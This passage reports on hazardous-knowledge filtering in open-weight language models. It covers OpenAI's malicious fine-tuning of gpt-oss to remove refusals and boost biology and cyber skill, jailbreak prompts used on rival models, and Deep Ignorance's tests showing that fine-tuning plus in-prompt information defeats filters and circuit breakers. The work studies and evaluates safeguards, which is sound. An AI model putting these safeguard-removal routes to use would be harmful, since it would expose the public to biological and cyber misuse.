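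Meta's published scores for Gemma 4 31B strongly suggest that Google's filtering did not remove much dual-use biology. Gemma scored 85.9% on the biology part of WMDP, about 61 points above guessing, and 80.5% on the chemistry part. The biology score is far too high to be explained by shortcuts in the test. Gemma also beat both Muse Glimmer and Qwen on VCT. Meta, which ran these tests, competes with Google, but it had no obvious reason to inflate Gemma's scores, and the tests are standard. The scores don't show that Google's filter failed, because Google never claimed that it would lower them.

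### Mistral

The French company Mistral discloses the least. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores developers on openness, quotes the company as writing, "We do not communicate on our training datasets." Mistral's stated reason is that the datasets and the logic of its training are proprietary. The Stanford researchers gave it zero for disclosing how it acquires data.

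Mistral's 2023 paper, "Mistral 7B", describes the model's architecture in detail but gives almost no information about the training text. When the company released the instruction-following version, it warned that the model had no moderation mechanism. In the one safety test the paper reports, the model declined all 175 unsafe requests when given a recommended system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text). Anyone running the model can delete that prompt, so it restricts the model only if the operator chooses to keep it.

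Two years later, Mistral was disclosing little more. The European Open Source AI Index, which records what developers publish about their models, found no information on the pretraining or fine-tuning data of Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025. It describes the model card as mainly about how to run the model. NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* lists that newer model's training data as text and images and the collection method as undisclosed. Nothing in Mistral's general policy suggests fuller disclosure for Large 4, released in October 2026.

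Mistral's silence about its training data doesn't mean that it does no filtering. It almost certainly removes spam and duplicates, as every competitive developer does, and it may also remove child abuse material and personal data. It could even have removed weapons knowledge, though a company that had paid for such a filter would have an obvious reason to mention it. Businesses and regulators choosing between open models can't take into account precautions that Mistral does not describe.

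The potential for harm has also grown since Mistral 7B. In Amazon's published comparisons, Mistral Large 4 scores 59.1% on a demanding coding benchmark, close to the 60.1% scored by Claude Opus 4.8, a closed Anthropic model of the previous generation. Coding skill is only loosely related to skill at cyberattacks, but it is one of the main skills they require.

### Amazon

Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026 with 1.1 trillion parameters, is the first open-weight model the company developed internally, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). The closest earlier models for comparison are Amazon's Nova family, which are closed.

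Amazon named the broad sources of Nova's training data. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* lists licensed, proprietary, open-source and publicly available material, and credits the company for stating how it acquired the data. In describing how it trained Nova's image and video models, Amazon called its filtering and deduplication pipelines "highly scalable" and named the Amazon cloud services that ran them, but did not say what the pipelines removed.

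Amazon did publish tests of hazardous capabilities. Its Frontier Model Safety Framework, issued around the Paris AI summit in 2025, requires an assessment of every release in three areas: CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. If a model crosses a critical threshold in any of them, Amazon must add safeguards or pause deployment. The company first published such an assessment for Nova Premier. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) was the next. Unlike Ergo, both models run on Amazon's own servers.

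Amazon (2026) emphasised coding, speed and cost when it announced Ergo. The results table covers 12 benchmarks in programming, science, machine learning and office work, none of which measures CBRN knowledge or the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Amazon describes one deliberate exclusion from the training data, the material for its internal test tasks, which it kept out so that Ergo could not have seen the answers. This shows that Amazon can keep chosen material out of a very large corpus.

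Amazon has little commercial reason to do the same with hacking knowledge, because it promotes Ergo as the best American open-weight model on all seven coding benchmarks it reports.

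## gpt-oss: OpenAI's reused filters and its worst-case fine-tuning test

OpenAI made a more specific claim about filtering an open-weight model than any of those four companies. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two text-only reasoning models, and said it had filtered their pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o, an earlier closed model. Before the release, OpenAI also tried to make the larger model as dangerous as it could through fine-tuning, and it published the results. They are useful for judging how much harm the model could do, but provide very little evidence about the filter.

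### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers the filter in two sentences, one under training data, which refers to GPT-4o's documentation, and one under safety measures. The accompanying paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), adds only that OpenAI "downsampled" several biology-related datasets, so the model saw about half as much of them.

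Neither document explains what the filter counted as hazardous, how accurate it was, or whether it used keywords, a classifier or both. Neither reports how much text the filter removed or compares the model with an otherwise identical one trained without it. The training data contained trillions of tokens, with an emphasis on science and coding, so removing even 1% would have cut tens of billions of tokens.

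It is also unclear whether the filter halved the biology data or whether that was a separate step. A CBRN filter tries to remove only dangerous documents, whereas downsampling normally removes documents from the whole dataset, including vaccine research. Downsampling is a weak way to remove knowledge because scientific papers repeat one another's methods, so half of them will still contain most of the information.

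Reusing an existing filter takes little work, but OpenAI built this one for a closed model that it can monitor. Releasing the weights would be a reason to filter more strictly, yet OpenAI does not mention adjusting the filter for gpt-oss.

There is little sign that filtering made the model worse at medicine. On HealthBench, a test of realistic health conversations, gpt-oss-120b scored 57.6%, nearly as high as OpenAI's much stronger o3 and well above the smaller o4-mini, both closed models. This suggests that the filter did not remove biomedical text on a large scale, although confirming it would require a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the filter.

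### How OpenAI attacked its own model

Developers of open-weight models had mostly tested whether the released version would refuse harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues considered this inadequate because a determined attacker would fine-tune the model first. They therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss themselves, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Meta and DeepSeek, by contrast, don't visibly ask what such an attacker could do.

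The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, access to specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. To simulate this attacker, the researchers trained a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, in which a model attempts tasks and rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. They did not release the resulting models.

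OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did about as well as before on general science questions. This fits the earlier evidence that refusals are easy to remove.

For biology, OpenAI then trained the model to use a web browser while answering specialist questions. It added exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, because early experiments had shown that the model trailed human experts most at that task. The training questions included the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, the usual benchmark of hazardous knowledge, so WMDP was no longer a fair test of the trained model.

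For cybersecurity, the researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, contest puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. The model practised on 264 challenges with a command line, standard security tools and a browser that blocked sites with published solutions. They kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

### Biology scores

OpenAI used four biology tests of its own. The tacit knowledge test consists of multiple-choice questions about things people usually learn by working in the field. Gryphon Free Response requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. In ProtocolQA, the model must explain how to fix a published laboratory protocol that contains an error. TroubleshootingBench uses the same task with unpublished protocols that scientists wrote down from their own work.

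All scores below are percentages. OpenAI tested o3 with a browser and with its refusals removed. The three Chinese open-weight models had no browser and no extra training, though the researchers used jailbreak prompts to get around refusals.

| Model | Tacit knowledge | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench | Gryphon Free Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, original | 68.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 | 0.0 |
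| Refusals removed | 67.0 | 22.5 | 23.7 | 62.5 |
| Refusals removed, browser added | 75.4 | 25.6 | 24.6 | 66.9 |
| Fully fine-tuned for biology | 75.7 | 28.2 | 25.7 | 71.5 |
| o3 | 76.9 | 39.2 | 32.2 | 72.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 23.8 | 18.4 | 74.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 | 76.8 |
| Human expert baseline | 80 | 54 | 36.4 | 20 |

The original model scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer. With refusals removed, it scored three times the expert baseline. The fully fine-tuned model came within about a point of o3 on this test and on tacit knowledge, but trailed it by 11 points on ProtocolQA and by more than six on TroubleshootingBench. Wallace and colleagues write that it beat o3 by a point on tacit knowledge, but their chart and the model card both show o3 slightly ahead.

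Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The specialist biology training added less than five points on every test and only 0.3 on tacit knowledge, where the browser added more than eight. Browsing is a form of in-context retrieval, so the highest scores in the table partly measure what the model could look up.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, ran further tests with OpenAI. They cover work with particular pathogens, common methods in molecular biology, and questions that only a few specialists could answer:

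| SecureBio test | Fully fine-tuned gpt-oss | o3 | DeepSeek R1, no browser | Perplexity Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pathogens | 53.6 | 49.0 | 44.1 | 50.6 |
| Molecular biology | 48.8 | 47.5 | 43.0 | 44.3 |
| World-class biology | 47.9 | 54.8 | 26.7 | 43.1 |

Perplexity's product served as a proxy for DeepSeek R1 with a browser, since that appears to be how Perplexity built it. The fine-tuned gpt-oss outperformed o3 on two of these three tests. The paper's summary that the model "underperforms" o3 therefore fairly describes OpenAI's tests but not SecureBio's, where the two models were about equal overall.

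The oddest result is on VCT, the test of practical virology. gpt-oss scored 42.2% with only its refusals removed, 38.2% with the browser added, and 36.4% with the biology training as well. Text-only models could attempt only 101 of the questions, so the whole drop is about six questions and may be chance. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Eric Wallace, the study's lead author, as calling the analysis a rough "upper bound" on possible harm. "Rough" is accurate, since the version meant to represent the worst case did not score highest on virology.

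### Cybersecurity scores

The cyber training achieved much less. On professional capture-the-flag challenges, the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3, and its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. Without hints, every model scored zero on five simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain several steps together.

Removing refusals didn't help much, because the original gpt-oss had never refused these exercises. Browsing didn't help much either. The model did not try the browser in 74% of attempts and found something useful with it in only 4%. The model mostly failed for reasons unrelated to security knowledge, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning promising approaches too early.

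Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the results and estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges given 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one attacking a live system would be more likely to get caught.

OpenAI disclosed a filter for CBRN material but none for hacking, so these scores are not evidence of whether filtering works. They also date from mid-2025, and models have since become far better at long tasks of this kind.

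### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine the fine-tuning method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. They made 22 recommendations, 17 of them from METR. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22, including nine of the 12 that reviewers marked as urgent.

METR saw an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini. These tests were a trial for the gpt-oss experiments, which OpenAI ran after receiving the recommendations. OpenAI would consider only proposals that it could carry out within 14 business days.

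Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA. METR regarded o3 as close to the "High" threshold, the capability level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards. It noted that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. A mistake in that test could therefore have changed the conclusion about risk.

In response to reviewers, OpenAI reran every model on a corrected ProtocolQA, after an earlier version had overstated their performance, and added the exercises in finding protocol errors to the training. TroubleshootingBench met the reviewers' request for a similar test whose answers weren't online. OpenAI also separated failures caused by refusals from failures caused by lack of ability. It rejected proposals to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria and to score every test on the model's best of several attempts.

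METR counted five of its six urgent recommendations as implemented and the sixth, on what "High" means in practice, as partly addressed. It had asked for clear criteria, such as which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI answered that it uses a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

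METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, but METR says it did not change its conclusions.

The review did not assess the filter. OpenAI's final guidelines for reviewers covered how to draw out dangerous capabilities and test for them, but not mitigations, which an earlier version had included. The threat model also excluded an important case for filtering, in which a biology start-up retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own research and then releases the weights. The start-up could restore much of the missing knowledge without meaning any harm.

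### Was gpt-oss below "High"?

OpenAI said it released gpt-oss mainly because the model stayed below the "High" threshold even after malicious fine-tuning and added little to what people could already do with open models.

In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged that o3 did not reach this level. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3 on OpenAI's own tests, so the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that it did not reach the level either.

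This reasoning depends heavily on OpenAI's judgment of o3. If that judgment was wrong, OpenAI could easily be wrong about gpt-oss too, and outsiders can't check either judgment against the threshold because OpenAI has not published it. The margin below the threshold may also have been small. In July 2025, less than three weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI published the system card for ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as "High" in biology and chemistry.

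The best evidence for OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss was below "High" is that the model was bad at fixing failed experiments. It scored 28.2% on ProtocolQA, about half the expert baseline, and fell more than ten points short of the baseline on TroubleshootingBench. Novices would need this kind of help more than experts, so it is a sensible place to look for a bottleneck. But these are written tests with mostly harmless content, and OpenAI did not observe any novices working in a laboratory with the model. The claim is plausible, but the published evidence doesn't show how far below "High" the model was.

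### Did it go beyond existing open models?

The comparison with other open models is better supported, at least for biology. The fully fine-tuned gpt-oss led the three Chinese models on three of OpenAI's four tests, by about one, four and seven points. On the fourth, Gryphon Free Response, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Thinking both beat it.

Even those leads probably overstate its advantage, because OpenAI gave gpt-oss a browser and specialist training that the other models did not get. The version with only its refusals removed, which is a fairer comparison, trailed the best Chinese model on three tests and led only on TroubleshootingBench, by about five points. An attacker with the assumed budget could presumably improve the Chinese models too.

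The argument also depended on timing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than that model. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the study, and OpenAI relied on them to argue that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. That argument would have been weaker if OpenAI had released the same model a few months earlier.

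Wallace and colleagues recognise that many small steps can add up to a dangerous level, a problem Meta's case for Muse Glimmer later raised, and they say developers should also consider absolute risk. For cybersecurity, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3, not with other open models.

Neither reason for release requires the filter to have worked. OpenAI could have made both arguments about an unfiltered model with the same scores.

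### The negative result on filtering

The paper contains one short experiment on the biology data. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which does about as well on general science and mathematics tests but did not have its biology data downsampled in the same way. If halving gpt-oss's biology data had mattered, o4-mini should have been better at biology, but it was no better after the researchers removed its refusals with the same training data they had used for gpt-oss.

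They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". Kyle O'Brien, the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, has called this a negative result.

The comparison with o4-mini is a negative result for halving the biology data, but much weaker evidence about the CBRN filter. Wallace and colleagues do not state whether o4-mini's data also went through that filter. If it did, the comparison could not have detected the filter's effect. The two models also differ in other ways, including factual recall. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions answered without a browser, o4-mini got 23.4% right and gpt-oss-120b got 16.8%. If gpt-oss-120b recalls fewer facts overall but performs comparably in biology, it may be relying on reasoning, or the biology tests may not depend much on rare facts.

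Given earlier experiments, it is also unsurprising that halving the relevant text had almost no effect. Removing half of it at random is like running a filter with 50% recall, and Shilov and colleagues found, as did Rathi and Radford, that the first few misses reduce a filter's effect the most. A strict filter might have had a large effect.

Wallace and colleagues also suggest, more hopefully, that if having less biology data did not hurt gpt-oss, attackers may gain little from training it on more. But they list as a limitation that restoring the documents the CBRN filter removed might improve the model further. They did not try this, although OpenAI knew what its filter had removed and so was better placed than anyone to do it. That experiment would have been the most direct test of whether the filter made gpt-oss harder to misuse.

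### Total risk and the filter's share of it

The study estimates how capable gpt-oss could become in an attacker's hands, whatever the reasons for its limits. That is the right thing to measure when deciding on a release, because the risk is the same whether the model lacks knowledge due to filtering or due to its small size. But the same scores could result from a very good filter or a useless one.

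The fully fine-tuned model's 36.4% score on VCT does not show how much the filter reduced its practical virology performance. Measuring that would require an unfiltered model fine-tuned in the same way. If that model also scored 36%, the filter would have had no effect, whereas a score of 55% would mean the filter had removed about a third of what the model could otherwise do on the test. OpenAI would have seen 36.4% and made the same release decision in either case.

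Training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, so training a second, unfiltered copy would have been expensive. The smaller gpt-oss-20b needed about a tenth as much computing. OpenAI could have trained an unfiltered version of it and measured what the filter did at that size.

Without an otherwise identical unfiltered model for comparison, the best clue to the filter's effect is gpt-oss's performance with its refusals removed and no browser to fill gaps in its knowledge. It scored 42.2% on VCT, slightly above DeepSeek R1's 40.7% and nearly twice the 22% that human experts average on the full test. If the filter was meant to remove practical virology knowledge, much of it remained. The filter may have had a narrower target, such as explicit instructions for making weapons, but none of these tests would show whether it removed those.

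### Later OpenAI models

Wallace and colleagues presented *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. In the abstract of the conference version, they no longer mention the decision to release the model and instead conclude that the "net new harm" is limited. The abstract contains no new finding about filtering.

OpenAI's next open-weight release, gpt-oss-safeguard, could not settle the matter either. OpenAI made this pair of models by training the gpt-oss models further, so they inherited the original pretraining data and any effects of the filtering. The models check text against a policy supplied by the user, and OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* measures how accurately they do so.

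GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's closed models, scored about 54% on VCT in 2026, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Any filtering OpenAI applied to the model's training data did not keep it from becoming very good at practical virology.

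## Deep Ignorance: an open test of filtering by EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI did not train an unfiltered copy of gpt-oss to compare with the filtered one. "Deep Ignorance", a study published in August 2025, the month gpt-oss was released, made that comparison with other models. O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the University of Oxford trained language models from scratch with and without text on hazardous biology, then tried to restore what the filter had removed. The filtered models knew much less about the subject, lost little ability in other areas, and were slow to relearn the removed material. But they could still use hazardous information in the prompt.

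The researchers released the unfiltered comparison model and 17 other models, along with their training data and code. As a precaution, they withheld the collection of removed documents. Companies rarely publish this much about pretraining, which O'Brien and colleagues attribute to competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits.

### The models and the filter

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters, which was small even by 2025 standards. The pretraining text came from about 410 million English web documents. The researchers used more science than usual in the mid-training text, with academic papers making up 23%, so that the unfiltered model would have enough biology knowledge for a loss to be measurable. They trained that model only until it passed 50% on the biology part of WMDP. One training run took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips, and the computing contract for all the runs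 was worth $476,000.

The filter started from 24,453 "proxy papers", which the WMDP team had collected on subjects close to biological weapons. The researchers used a Llama model to extract technical terms from about 15,000 of them and check whether each term was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if proxy papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances in the labelled biology papers, which left 6,178 terms. The list still covers a lot of ordinary medicine. A published sample includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory B cells" and "bioinformatics".

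The second stage was a classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were journal papers, but the web also has lectures, news stories and exam questions. So the researchers had a Llama model rewrite papers in those forms and label about 75,000 web pages.

They concentrated on two versions of the filter:

- The strong filter used only the keyword list and dropped every document with two or more listed terms. This removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of mid-training documents.
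- The weak filter treated the pretraining text in the same way, but in mid-training the classifier reviewed each document the list had flagged. This removed 4.96% of mid-training documents. The researchers replaced them with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared.

Each model trained on 550 billion tokens in total. Filtering left less text, so the filtered models trained on a little of it twice.

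Using both stages throughout would add 0.83% to the computation needed to train one model, and the weak filter added 0.61%. About half of the 0.83% comes from generating the rewritten examples, which a developer would need to do only once. The increase looks larger in machine time, because the full filtering run occupied 80 H100s for a day and a half, or about 2,900 chip-hours, compared with 15,600 to train a model. The H100s may have been idle for much of the run, since the keyword search runs on ordinary processors. A developer can reuse the filtered text for later models.

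### What the filter removed by mistake

The researchers did not measure the filter's accuracy on the real training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. Instead, they looked at a few randomly chosen documents that the weak filter had removed from the mid-training text. These included a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament cut short by Covid-19, a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave, and a programmer's question about protecting code from reverse engineering. Translation exercises also caused errors, probably because the classifier had learned only from English text.

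These mistakes are embarrassing but do little harm, as a model can learn about basketball from other documents. The removed journal papers may matter more. They included a review of whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease and a study of patients with hepatitis B. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters probably have a high false-positive rate and expect better engineering to reduce it.

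### Scores with and without the filter

The table gives the main results in percent, along with the above-chance reduction, r, for the two stricter versions of WMDP. The robust test leaves out the guessable questions, and the cloze test leaves out the answer options. The light filter is a third version of the filter, which used the classifier in both stages and removed only documents that it scored above 0.5.

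| Model | Removed in pretraining | Removed in mid-training | Robust test | r | Cloze test | r | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered twin | 0 | 0 | 43.0 | – | 36.3 | – | 44.9 |
| Light filter | 0.94 | 2.02 | 38.0 | 0.28 | 29.4 | 0.61 | 44.1 |
| Weak filter | 8.42 | 4.96 | 34.0 | 0.50 | 26.8 | 0.84 | 44.8 |
| Strong filter | 8.42 | 9.36 | 35.4 | 0.42 | 24.4 | 1.05 | 43.2 |

The strong and weak filters each removed about half of the twin's advantage on the robust test and nearly all of it on the cloze test. The difference between the two filters is too small to mean much, because the sampling error on each test is one to two points and the weak filter did better on one test and worse on the other.

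The light filter removed about a ninth as much pretraining text as the strong filter and had roughly 60% of the effect. This might appeal to a developer worried about losing useful text, but the researchers did not try to fine-tune the hazardous knowledge back into the model trained with the light filter, so the effect's durability is unknown.

On the full WMDP biology test, including guessable questions, the unfiltered twin scored 52.8%, the weakly filtered model 41.2% and the strongly filtered model 39.9%. The filtered models still scored 57% and 49% on the 405 guessable questions, so some of their apparent retained knowledge was probably skill at spotting the most likely option.

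Models can probably still guess some answers in the robust set without knowing the subject. The three models that the researchers used to find guessable questions scored between 50% and 55% on the full test when shown only the answer options. They would still have scored between 27% and 34% on the questions left after the cut, so a model with no knowledge of the subject may score above 25%. If it would score 30%, the weak filter removed about 69% of the twin's advantage, rather than the 50% calculated from a 25% baseline.

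A filtered model might also do badly because it has seen fewer exam-style questions. To check, the researchers trained the twin and the weakly filtered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice exercises. Both gained about two points on the robust test and the gap between them stayed the same, which suggests that the filtered model scores lower because it lacks knowledge.

The results suggest that filtering did little harm to general ability, but not that it improved it. MMLU scores fell by 0.1 points with the weak filter and 1.7 with the strong one, and scores on two tests of common sense moved by less than a point. The average of the four general tests rose from 56.1% to 57.9% with the weak filter, but nearly all of that gain came from LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. LAMBADA scores were erratic throughout. According to EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*,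 the page that accompanies the unfiltered twin, the twin's own score fell from 63% to 47% during mid-training, with no filter involved.

O'Brien and colleagues limit their claim of no performance loss to subjects outside biology. Given what the filter removed, a virologist or a doctor would probably find the filtered model worse than the unfiltered one.

### Circuit breaking

The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a way of suppressing knowledge in a finished model. Circuit breaking trains small sets of additional weights to disrupt the model's internal activity on hazardous text while leaving it unchanged on ordinary text. The disruption is meant to be large enough that the activity no longer carries the original information and the model's answers become incoherent. A stronger version adds latent adversarial training, which teaches the model to resist deliberate disturbances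 to its internal activity.

Before any attack, circuit breaking looks better than filtering. Its stronger version lowered the unfiltered model's scores to 27.4% on the robust test and 24.4% on the cloze test, with MMLU at 42.7%. Circuit breaking also needs no new pretraining run, so a developer that tested only without attacks would have little reason to filter.

Circuit breaking worked better than filtering against prompts that included example questions with their answers, while filtering worked better on average against prompts containing automatically optimised strings of text. The researchers also attacked the models by directly altering their internal activity. This worked surprisingly well against the filtered models on multiple-choice questions but not on the cloze test, and the researchers suspect that it mostly improved the models' guessing.

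Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the best protection overall. A model with the weak filter and the stronger form of circuit breaking scored 30.0% on the robust test, 23.9% on the cloze test and 43.5% on MMLU.

### Resistance to fine-tuning

The main advantage of filtering appeared when the researchers trained the models on the subject that had been filtered out. This training made two passes through the proxy papers, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The model with circuit breaking scored as high as the unfiltered baseline after only a little training. The filtered models also improved, but they still scored clearly below the baseline at the end.

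O'Brien and colleagues call a model tamper-resistant if its WMDP score stays below the unfiltered baseline after the attack. A filtered model could therefore regain most of the score it had lost and still count as resistant. They use "robustness" to mean withstanding any amount of good training data, and they did not expect filtering to achieve that.

The researchers stopped the attack at 10,000 steps. A longer attack, or a better one of the same length, might have closed the gap, as they acknowledge. The attack was small, using less than 0.1% as many tokens as the original training and about 17 hours of fine-tuning on two H200 chips. Tampering with a filtered model took more than ten times as much effort as defeating earlier safeguards, but those had taken very little effort to defeat.

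The researchers think an attacker would struggle most to find the right text. As support, they note that WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make, and they estimate that a good set of training papers might cost tens of thousands of dollars. These figures are a loose guide, since the $200,000 also paid for the test questions. Dangerous material should be harder to assemble than harmless proxy papers, but nobody has established how much of it an attacker would need.

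In the ICLR conference version of the paper, O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model on text that the filter had removed, which OpenAI had not tried with gpt-oss. They used the 80,000 removed mid-training documents that the classifier had scored as most hazardous. These restored less of the WMDP score than the same number of tokens from the proxy papers, especially on the cloze test. This supports the view that well-chosen text matters more than volume, but the WMDP questions were drawn from the proxy papers, which gave those papers an unfair advantage. The researchers also expect that access to everything the filter had removed would narrow the difference.

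Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles with no hazardous biology weakened circuit breaking, but it did not affect the filtered models' scores. This may be the most practical benefit of filtering for open-weight developers, since users are unlikely to undo it by accident.

Filtering can be less durable in other kinds of model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on the removed protein families restored performance almost completely, although larger models needed more computation.

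### Information in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. On the researchers' 1,000 questions about biology abstracts, the filtered model scored close to chance without the abstract, but nearly as well as its unfiltered counterpart when the prompt included it.

Adding circuit breaking to filtering helped, because circuit breaking disrupts any processing of the subject, wherever the information comes from. Models with both protections often failed to answer even when the prompt contained the answer. But fine-tuning removes circuit breaking, and when the researchers fine-tuned a model and then gave it the abstract, every defence they had tested failed.

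This combination is a realistic threat to an open-weight model because anyone who downloads the model can do both. The two defences protect against different attacks, but an attacker can remove one and then bypass the other.

O'Brien and colleagues thought this weakness could be useful in closed models. A company could filter hazardous biology out of a model, then connect the model to a database on the subject only for users it trusts, such as vaccine researchers.

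### Training on false documents

Deep Ignorance also tested whether adding false information to the training data would help more than filtering alone. The researchers had Claude rewrite the proxy papers in two ways and added the results to the mid-training text of strongly filtered models. One set contained errors that a non-expert would probably miss. The other was close to nonsense, with biothreat facts replaced by school-level cell biology. In one example, anthrax, a bacterium, became a "nuclear, cellular, acidic, mitochondrial virus".

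Training the models on false papers did not work. It slightly slowed relearning on multiple-choice questions but often raised scores on other tests. The researchers were surprised, because an earlier, smaller experiment at Anthropic had planted false beliefs. They suspect that text that sounded like biology made the models better at picking plausible options. They also rewrote each paper separately, so the errors did not form a consistent false account that a model could learn.

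Training on invented biology may have failed partly because of the test. A model that had firmly learned a coherent set of falsehoods should score below chance, and WMDP was not designed to detect that. Still, this evidence gives developers no reason to adopt the method. A model trained this way could also mislead legitimate users in ways that a model without the knowledge would not.

### Why toxic text is different

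Other researchers had filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues tested two models from that work, one filtered and one unfiltered, each with 1.7 billion parameters. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance.

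The researchers speculate that a model can learn to be rude or agree to a bad request from almost any text, because neither takes special knowledge, while facts about virology are precise and come from a small part of the corpus. This explanation is plausible and fits both sets of results. If it is right, filtering can limit what a model is able to explain without making it less likely to try.

### From 7 billion parameters to frontier models

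Even the unfiltered twin scored only 43% on the robust test, compared with 65% for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size trained on far more text. Larger models score higher still. Meta's Muse Spark scored 88% on the full biology test, compared with the twin's 53%. The study shows that filtering can keep a weak model weak in one subject. A frontier model trains on a much larger corpus, so a filter that misses the same small share of hazardous documents lets through many more of them, and the model may also learn more from each one.

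A bigger uncertainty is whether a capable model could work out hazardous facts from the general science it still has, as one reader suggested when O'Brien announced the results online in 2025. The only sure way to prevent that would be to remove much of physics and chemistry, or to make the model worse at solving problems. The reader accepted that models at the time were poor at this but doubted that they would stay so. Tests on a 6.9-billion-parameter model can't settle the question because a model of that size reasons poorly in general.

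The models also had no post-training. EleutherAI warns that they often repeat themselves and do not follow instructions, so the researchers couldn't test whether a filtered assistant would still help a novice plan an experiment or find out why one had failed. Multiple-choice questions measure whether a model recognises facts. A drop from 43% to 34% is good evidence that it recognises fewer of them, but doesn't show how much less it could help an attacker.

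The filter was also unusually well matched to the WMDP test, because its keyword list came from the papers that the questions were based on. A developer trying to anticipate real threats would have no such guide, and its filter might miss dangerous subjects that nobody had thought to label. However, the same overlap made the fine-tuning attack unusually strong, so it did not always favour the filter.

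The study covered only biology. O'Brien was interested in whether a filter could also remove knowledge of cyberattacks without making a model worse at ordinary programming. O'Brien thought this might be difficult, but had once thought the same about filtering biology.

### O'Brien's reassessment

The study's first publicity made stronger claims than the paper. In the University of Oxford's August 2025 news release, *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, co-author Stephen Casper said the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. However, the filtered models' scores had risen under fine-tuning. The release also described the filter as removing "only the relevant materials", which is hard to reconcile with the basketball tournament example. Its title refers to performing dangerous tasks,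 but the study did not test whether models could perform them.

In autumn 2026 O'Brien wrote online that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models, since attackers can fine-tune them on the missing material or supply it in the prompt. O'Brien cited the results of *Deep Ignorance* and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), and worried that *Deep Ignorance* had "painted a too rosy picture". The paper had reported the experiments and their limitations, but presented them as a demonstration of what filtering could do. O'Brien now thought it should have led with filtering's failure against someone who has the weights.

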